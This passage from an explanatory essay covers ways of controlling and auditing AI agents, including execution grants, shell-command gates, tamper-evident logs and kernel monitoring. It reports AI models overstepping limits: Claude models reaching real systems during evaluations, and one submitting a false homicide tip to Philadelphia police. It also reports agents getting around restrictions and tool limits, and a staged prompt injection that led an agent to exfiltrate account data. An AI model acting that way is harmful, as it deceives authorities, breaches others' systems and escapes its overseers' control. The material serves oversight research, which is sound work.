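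The conversion first extracts the fields that matter for execution and discards the rest, including the model's explanation of why it wants the action. A calm reason can't influence a decision if the gate never receives it. The conversion then fills in default values, replaces synonyms with terms from a fixed vocabulary, and puts the fields in a fixed order. In Fatmi's example, the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production" and two structured requests, one of which uses the word "release", all become:

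    Operation: deploy
    Resource: payments
    Parameters: environment = production
    Scope of impact: environment

The system computes a hash of this form. The gate evaluates the form, and the executor accepts only an approval that carries the matching hash. An approval can have an expiry date, and an operator can revoke it before use. When the gate refers an action to a person, the person's consent becomes part of the state, and the gate evaluates the action again before the action can run.

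The component that performs the conversion is one more parser, and Fatmi lists it among the parts that users have to trust. It can lose information. In one of Fatmi's examples, three requests to send an email receive the same hash, although the message in one ends with an extra space. This hardly matters in an email, but in some file formats a space at the end of a line changes the meaning. If the executor used the original request instead of the canonical form, it would again be running something slightly different from what the gate had judged. The executor should therefore work from the canonical form, and the conversion should not change the content.

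Fatmi also requires that any two requests with the same effects receive the same form, and that a change in meaning produce a different form. No program can do this for arbitrary shell commands, because it would have to decide whether any two programs behave alike, which Rice's theorem rules out. For a fixed list of operations, such as deploying a service or sending an email, someone can define in advance which requests are equivalent. Even then, Fatmi excludes executors that ignore the gate's decisions and implicit side effects of the tools.

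Because identical requests have identical hashes, Faramesh can also prevent accidental repetition. In a test with a million copies of one request, spread over 64 concurrent workers, the action never ran twice. But some repetition is intentional, as when an agent runs the same tests after every edit, so the policy has to identify the actions that may run more than once.

### From an approval to an outside effect

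*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions that must hold between approving an action and running it. The gate may evaluate an action only when every value that matters is already fixed. It may not evaluate a plan to "pay the supplier" if the account will be chosen later.

They also separate the decision from the authority to act on it. A release contract records the gate's decision, the action it covers, and the policy and evidence it was based on. An execution grant, issued on the basis of that contract, permits the action once. Redemption occurs when the executor presents the grant and the action takes place. An "allow" in a log may show only that a decision exists, not that anyone issued or used a grant.

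In the paper's example, a company permits a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to Alice. An agent proposes to send her 7,500, and the gate approves. If the recipient then changes to Bob, the executor rejects the transfer because it no longer matches the grant. The executor also rejects a transfer if the evidence of approval has expired. A used, expired or revoked grant can never become valid again.

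At redemption, the executor checks that the policy, the evidence and the relevant context are the same as when the gate decided, because an approval can go out of date even if the action stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading order that the gate approves under version 41 of the agent's authority. While the order waits in a queue, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. The component that guards the market then rejects the order, and the agent needs a new approval. Shajari tested the approach in one trading setup with a simulated broker.

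Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested a small implementation of the transfer example. It gave the expected result in all 34 test decisions and all 15 checks of how contracts and grants behave. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant succeeded. The grants were stored in one program's memory and no real money moved, so the tests show that the rules can be implemented but provide little evidence of how well they would work in a payment system.

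An approval supports a claim about an effect in the outside world only under further conditions:

1. The effect requires the grant.
2. The final check, the use of the grant and the effect happen as one indivisible step.
3. The component that performs the action does exactly what the grant describes.
4. Other routes to the same effect are closed, or have controls of their own.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues add that anyone who claims a deployment is secure should state which effects it protects, which components can cause them, where it checks grants, which components and keys it trusts, which other routes it has closed, and which failures it doesn't cover.

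An agent with a general-purpose shell will often fail these conditions. If the agent can read a file containing the password for a payment service, a script can make a transfer without any grant. A grant for "git status" doesn't describe a hook that git starts. A local gate also usually can't update its own records and complete a remote server's action in one step. If it marks the grant as used before the transfer and then crashes, the transfer may never happen. If it waits until after the transfer, a crash in between may let the agent send the money twice. Avoiding both problems requires help from the server, which could, for example, recognise and refuse a repeated request.

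### Do agents need the full shell?

Developers have good reason to dislike restricted plans and typed actions, because models have learned to write shell commands and much of the shell's usefulness comes from combining programs in ways nobody planned. ShellPlan accepted only 28.5% of the NL2Bash commands, and someone has to write a specification for every new program. Typed actions take similar work, since someone must define each operation before an agent can use it.

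Folder changes and one missing program caused most of the read-only escalations in the recorded sessions, and Li considers both fixable. Existing gates also interrupt ordinary work. On the SWE-bench sessions, one shipped gate admitted 73.0% of the read-only steps, slightly fewer than ShellPlan. In another test, ShellPlan escalated 12 of 161 read-only commands and allowed none of 316 commands that were not read-only. Among the shipped gates with a comparable policy, those that escalated less than 4% of the read-only commands each allowed between 12 and 53 of those 316.

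Tests and builds are a harder problem for ShellPlan, because a programmer has little use for an agent that can't run a project's tests. When Li added pytest to the permitted programs, 44 of 398 approved commands, all of them pytest runs, had effects that the policy prohibited. Many may have been harmless, since test runners often save caches and reports, but no one could tell that from the approval. Approved commands that used only specified programs had no such effects, apart from the index refreshes that Li exempts.

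Full shell syntax would not have made those test runs safer or more useful. The uncertainty comes from the project's own code, which pytest runs however the agent writes the command. The objection therefore combines the need to run arbitrary programs with the need for arbitrary shell syntax. Agents do need to run arbitrary programs, but the evidence that they need arbitrary syntax is much weaker, at least for frontier models, which usually found another way to write what they wanted.

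A harness could run a bound plan without asking when every program in it has a specification, and use a sandbox or a rehearsal for everything else. But it can't assume that a sandbox is already in place. When Li connected ShellPlan to an existing coding agent, ShellPlan's commands ran under an account with few privileges but outside the agent's own sandbox. ShellPlan had not loosened any restriction, but a permitted test run in that setup would have been less contained than the user might have assumed.

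## Recording the effect as well as the request

ShellPlan controls which programs it starts, but not what pytest does once it is running. For test runs, builds and every command that a harness still passes to a shell, an overseer who wants to know what changed has to rely on the record. Much of the recent work on agent records aims to stop people from altering them unnoticed. But an unaltered record can still be wrong if the component that wrote it had wrong or incomplete information.

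### Authentic records and true records

A record is authentic if it still has the content its author gave it, and true if that content matches what happened. Suppose r is the log entry for a command s that ran in the state σ. A signature on r can show that

r today = r when the harness wrote it.

An overseer looking for damage also needs to know that

r when the harness wrote it = a correct account of Eff(s, σ).

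A signature on a log entry is not evidence that the entry is correct. Joshi's harness reported "aborted before completion" for a command that then ran to the end. If the harness had signed that entry, the signature would verify even though the entry was wrong.

A plain text file that anyone can edit may be accurate, but an overseer has little reason to trust it if somebody could gain by changing it. So authenticity is worth having, particularly when the log might embarrass the person who keeps it.

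### What tamper evidence provides

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that intercepts an agent's tool calls and stores each one as an event with eight fields. Five of them record the tool call the model proposed, the gate's decision, any human approval, the command that ran, and its effects. The other three record the material the agent had consulted, the software versions, and any other agent that delegated the task. Because the proposed call and the executed command have separate fields, the record keeps both versions if a harness rewrites the arguments.

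The recorder protects these events in three layers:

1. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry. If somebody edits an entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next one.
2. After every 100 entries, the recorder combines their hashes into a single value, M, that depends on all of them. It then links this batch to the one before by computing R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}), where t is the number of the batch, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. A missing batch breaks the link.
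3. It publishes each R_t on a public blockchain, where the log's owner can't change it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the layers by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The table gives the share of attempts that the verifier detected.

| Kind of tampering | Hash chain only | With batches | With published values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
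| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing two people different histories | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against. Neither local layer detected a second version of the history, because each version is consistent on its own. Only a value published earlier can show which version the owner had committed to.

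The protection adds little delay or expense. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging. Publishing the values for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on an inexpensive network. These figures come mainly from artificial workloads on one computer, but even a much slower recorder would hardly delay an agent that waits seconds for each model reply.

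Bindschaedler and colleagues say they don't aim for a complete record. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, and the missing entry doesn't break the chain. They also can't guarantee that entries written after an intruder takes over the machine are true. The intruder can write false entries with correct hashes, although the published values still protect most of what the recorder stored before the break-in. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest making the recorder harder to bypass by running it on hardware that can prove which software it is running, but they have not built this.

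The field for effects can hold the tool's return value, an error, a reply from another system, or a list of what changed. A recorder placed at the tool call already receives the return value, but that value can leave out changes the tool made. For example, "git status" returns the text on the screen, which doesn't indicate that git also rewrote its index. Unless another component watches the files, the field will contain only git's own output.

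### Four possible authors of a record

Four components could each write an account of the same action, based on different information.

| Author | Information available to it | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The user's request, its own tool call, and the results it received | Its reason for the call, and any effect missing from those results |
| Harness | The call, the gate's decision, the text passed to the shell, the exit status and the time | The label, and whether a command has really stopped |
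| Tool, such as git | The arguments and settings it used, and the files it wrote itself | What its helper programs did, and whether its idea of success is the user's |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections made | Which request an event belongs to, and why it happened |

The model is the weakest source of evidence about an effect, because everything it receives about the effect comes through the harness. If the shell saves a note without the price and returns nothing, nothing in the model's input contradicts "I saved the note". However, of the four sources, only the model can give a reason for the action.

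The operating system performs the file operations itself, so it can record them without relying on anyone's description. But each event it records is only a small step. Saving one document can involve opening a temporary file, writing to it, renaming it and deleting the old version, and none of these events shows that the user asked for a letter.

A second log entry helps confirm an action's effect only if it draws on a separate source of information about that effect. In the log line for "git status", the command text and the label both derive from the model's request. They would agree even if git had written a hundred files, so an overseer can't use their agreement to confirm what the command did.

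### Coverage, fidelity and the missing field

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose measures for whether an overseer could reconstruct what an agent did. Two of them concern individual actions:

action coverage = relevant actions in the record ÷ all relevant actions

record fidelity = required fields that survive ÷ all required fields, for each recorded action.

In one example, an agent queries a database, and the log records that a query took place but not the query's text or the data it returned. A log with an entry for every action has complete coverage and can look thorough, but it can be nearly useless if its fidelity is this poor.

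Coverage is hard to measure because its denominator includes actions missing from the log, which someone has to count from another source. The same problem arises when the log omits whole stages of a task. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocked an agent's first email. The agent changed the text, tried again and got a person's approval. If the record contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether it was an ordinary message or a second attempt to get around the policy. They also note that a stage missing from the log may not have happened, or the log may not have captured it.

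Their main formal result concerns policies that a program can check from the record. Checking a policy π against a log L gives one of three answers: comply, violate, or ⊥, which means that the record can't settle the question. Let F be the set of fields that π requires. The proposition is that

if some field in F is missing from every entry that could help decide π, then π(L) = ⊥.

Checking the policy "no command labelled read changes a project file" requires each command's label and a list of the files it changed. A log that records only the tool's name, the command text, the gate's decision and the exit status lacks that list. It therefore cannot be used to check the policy for any command, and adding more entries of the same kind would not help.

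Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result, and it comes close to restating what "required" means. It also depends on the policy's wording. If a rule forbids both writing files and using the network, one recorded connection proves a violation even if the log has no field for files. But the third answer is useful in practice, because without it a program that finds no recorded violation will probably report that the agent complied.

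Adding the missing field can make the record misleading if the wrong component fills it in. Suppose a harness adds "files changed: none" to every command on its read-only list without checking the disk. The policy check, which was undecidable before, now returns "comply" for all of those commands, wrongly including any that started a filter or rewrote the index. The record therefore needs to identify the source of each field as well as its value.

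Nian and colleagues measured the delay added by Aegis, their program for intercepting tool calls, to show that better records need not slow an agent much. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. This includes extracting the arguments, the round trip to the checking service, looking for signs of risk, and applying the policy. The same process produces signed, hash-chained log entries. In a separate test, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that its developers had selected, but also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls.

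Each entry contains the tool's name, its full arguments, its output, the time and the decision. The 8.3 milliseconds therefore covers checking a request and recording these details. It doesn't cover tracking which files changed or which programs started. Nian and colleagues also haven't yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

### Watching from the operating system

*AgentSight* gets that missing information from the kernel, the central part of the operating system. A program has to go through the kernel to start another program, open a file or connect to a network. These requests change more slowly than agent frameworks do, so a monitor in the kernel doesn't need a new version for every harness.

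AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe. It collects two streams:

- The first contains the prompts sent to the model and the model's replies. These cross the network in encrypted form, so AgentSight copies them at the point where the encryption library has the readable text.
- The second contains events such as a program starting, a file opening or a connection to another computer. AgentSight follows the agent's program and everything that it starts, directly or indirectly, and ignores the rest of the computer.

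AgentSight then combines three clues to infer which reply caused which event. The first is descent. If the harness started Bash and Bash started git, git's events belong to the agent. The second is time, since an event that closely follows a reply is more likely to result from it. AgentSight uses windows of 100 to 500 milliseconds. The third is matching text, such as a file name that appears in both the reply and the event. A second language model then reads the combined trace and explains anything suspicious.

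For a project that uses exif to compare photos, this method would fill the gap that the command text leaves. The harness logs "git diff", while the kernel events include git starting exif, even though nobody had to predict it or read the project's settings. An entry that drew on all the available authors might look like this:

    Purpose (model): Review changes to the photos
    Requested (model): git diff
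    Decision (gate): allowed, from the read-only list
    Passed to the shell (harness): git diff
    Programs started (operating system): bash, git, exif
    Files written (operating system): converted text,
      stored in the repository
    Effects on other machines: not observed

An overseer who reads this entry can reject the gate's label, because the entry also contains evidence against the label from a different source.

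The developers measured AgentSight's overhead by running Claude Code on three tasks, each three times with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, exploring a code project took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% (1.1 seconds) and compiling a project 0.4%, an average of 2.9%. Model response times vary, so with so few runs some of these differences may be chance.

The AgentSight paper also describes three cases. In one, a staged attack, an agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with hidden text. The agent followed that text, read a file that lists the computer's user accounts, and sent it to an outside server, supposedly as part of the build. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model rated an attack very likely because the actions did not fit the agent's stated goal. A log of tool calls could have shown this as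 a successful build step.

The other two cases were not attacks. In one, an agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments and got the same error each time. In the other, six agents working on one project delayed each other by locking files, which no single agent's log would have shown clearly.

The cases show that the method can work, but not how reliably. The developers staged one attack and detected it. They don't report how often the second model would raise an alarm over ordinary work, or how often the three clues would link an event to the wrong reply. If somebody starts a build by hand while the agent is editing the same files, time and file names could both point to the agent, and only descent would show that the agent didn't start the build.

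### Matching every change to a record

Once an independent list of changes exists, a program can compare it with the log. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) proposes a two-way check, in which every change must have a matching record of success and every record of success must have a matching change.

Each item in the comparison is a pair that consists of a kind of action and its target, such as (write, notes.txt). Let D be the collection of changes that took place and S the collection of actions that the log lists as successful. Both count repetitions, so two messages to the same person are two items. The check passes if

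D = S.

Otherwise, the program checks D \ S, the changes without a record, and S \ D, the records without a change. Metere distinguishes four ways D and S can differ. In the table, an agent is supposed to write a file called notes.txt.

| Case | Changes found (D) | Records of success (S) | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | notes.txt | notes.txt | Nothing |
| Gate bypass | notes.txt, cache.txt | notes.txt | A change to cache.txt |
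| Audit forgery | None | notes.txt | A record for notes.txt |
| Silent failure | notes.txt, half written | None, because the entry is marked "failed" | A change to notes.txt |
| Wrong target | notes-old.txt | notes.txt | A change to notes-old.txt and a record for notes.txt |

A silent failure and a bypass both leave a change with no matching success in the log. To tell them apart, an overseer has to search the log for an entry marked "failed". The command that Joshi's harness reported as aborted would also appear as an unmatched change if it changed anything.

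The names imply more wrongdoing than the comparison can establish. When "git status" refreshes the index, it makes a change without a record, which the check would classify as a gate bypass. The check would classify every cache file left by a test run the same way. Whoever sets up the check has to decide which changes belong in D, which is the same choice as deciding what belongs in the watched state M behind the label "read-only". "Audit forgery" may likewise mean only that a tool reported success too early. If an agent makes one unrecorded change and the log contains one false success, the remainder looks exactly like a wrong target.

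The comparison also ignores content, order and time. In the note example, the extra shell dropped the price and saved "It costs", but the check still passes because the agent changed note.txt and the log has a successful write to it. The check can establish that the agent wrote to the right file the right number of times, but not that it wrote the correct text.

Metere tested the check on 1,600 samples of chat messages, half of them legitimate and half adversarial. A hardened agent runtime with the check classified every sample correctly, while an existing runtime without it detected none of the four mismatches. Metere wrote both the hardened runtime and the test. Neither result is surprising, because comparing two lists finds every difference if both are correct, and a runtime that doesn't keep such a log can't make the comparison.

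Obtaining D is the hard part in practice. If the harness compiles the list of changes from its own tool calls, D and S come from the same source, and comparing them won't reveal anything the harness missed. A list from the operating system or from a comparison of the disk before and after would be independent, and *AgentSight* gives some idea of the overhead of collecting it. For messages and payments, the list has to come from the service that handled them.

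Metere excludes several problems from the check. An agent that only reads confidential data changes nothing, so D and S still match. The check can also miss changes that somebody makes and reverses before it runs, and it doesn't protect against an insider whose harmful actions are all logged. It doesn't test whether an action was what the user wanted.

### Purpose, volume and reads

Kernel events don't record an action's purpose either. In the example of the deleted file, the events are identical whether the user asked for the deletion or poisoned text induced it. Li and colleagues, who give that example, propose a record that links each action to the goal, context and reasoning that preceded it, so that an auditor can trace a deletion back to the text that prompted it. Bindschaedler and colleagues choose to leave reasoning out. They consider it too unstable to use as evidence because it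 varies between models and versions, and they also cite privacy and contractual problems.

Leaving the agent's reasoning out of the evidence seems right when an overseer needs to establish an effect, because the agent has less information about effects than any other source in the record. But an investigator who already knows the effect and is looking for its cause would lose a useful lead. Bindschaedler and colleagues do record hashes of the documents the agent had consulted, which preserve part of that lead without relying on the model's own account.

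A complete record can also be too large to use. In the case with six agents, 3,153 events remained even after AgentSight had merged related ones. Structuring the record helps. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a log and searched for the policy check that had evaluated it. A text search of the plain log returned 79 entries, including the right one, while a search on the field for policy decisions returned only the right one. But the searcher has to know what to look for, and a search for policy decisions won't find an action that no policy covered.

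Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard this becomes at the scale of a large developer. Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems in four security evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have had internet access. That set was missing some transcripts that should have been included. Anthropic came across them in August, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

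Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, and no others that were as serious. The evidence of the January incident had existed for more than six months before anyone recognised it.

Part of the difficulty was that the transcripts wrongly described the model's environment as a simulation. A reader who believed this would have interpreted the model's actions as harmless practice, even if the transcript recorded each command accurately. A separate list of network connections would probably have shown much sooner which evaluations had reached the internet.

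Methods that compare the state before and after an action have trouble detecting reads, because a file looks the same after it is read. A kernel monitor can record that a program opened the file, but this makes the log much larger, since compiling a project may involve opening thousands of files. The record also doesn't show what happened to the contents. An agent might open a file containing passwords to change one setting, or to copy the passwords into its next message.

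Recording more of what an agent reads also creates a second copy of any confidential data. AgentSight captures readable prompts and replies, which may include anything the user has told the model. Bindschaedler and colleagues reduce the risk by encrypting each event with its own key and keeping only hashes in the log. The owner can then give an auditor the keys to, for example, three events out of a thousand. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with privacy law but don't propose a solution.

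### A tip sent to the Philadelphia police

Monitors on the agent's own computer can't observe what happens on somebody else's. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes such cases, in which Claude acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. It groups the behaviours into four categories: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, working around a restriction to reach protected data, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching pages. Anthropic considers that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

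In the best-known case, reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder, with a form for sending information to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the false tip it submitted, which described seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

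Anthropic informed the police on October 7, as CBS News reports in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

None of the methods for recording effects would have identified this action as a problem by itself. A tamper-evident log could have preserved the submission exactly. A kernel monitor could have recorded a connection to the police website, much like the connections to the other pages the model visited that day. The two-way check would have found one submission and one record of it. The action was a problem because the message was untrue and went to people who investigate murders, and neither fact appears in the kernel's events or in a success code from the website.

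A rule that made the harness hold back every form submission on a live website would have caught this one, because submissions are easy to recognise even when their consequences are not. It would also have interrupted many harmless searches, which often use forms too. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic instead turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

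The tip's effect depended on what the police did with it. Their system had flagged it as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. Anthropic could learn this only from the police, because its own records would have been the same if the police had sent a detective to the street named in the message or contacted the victim's family.
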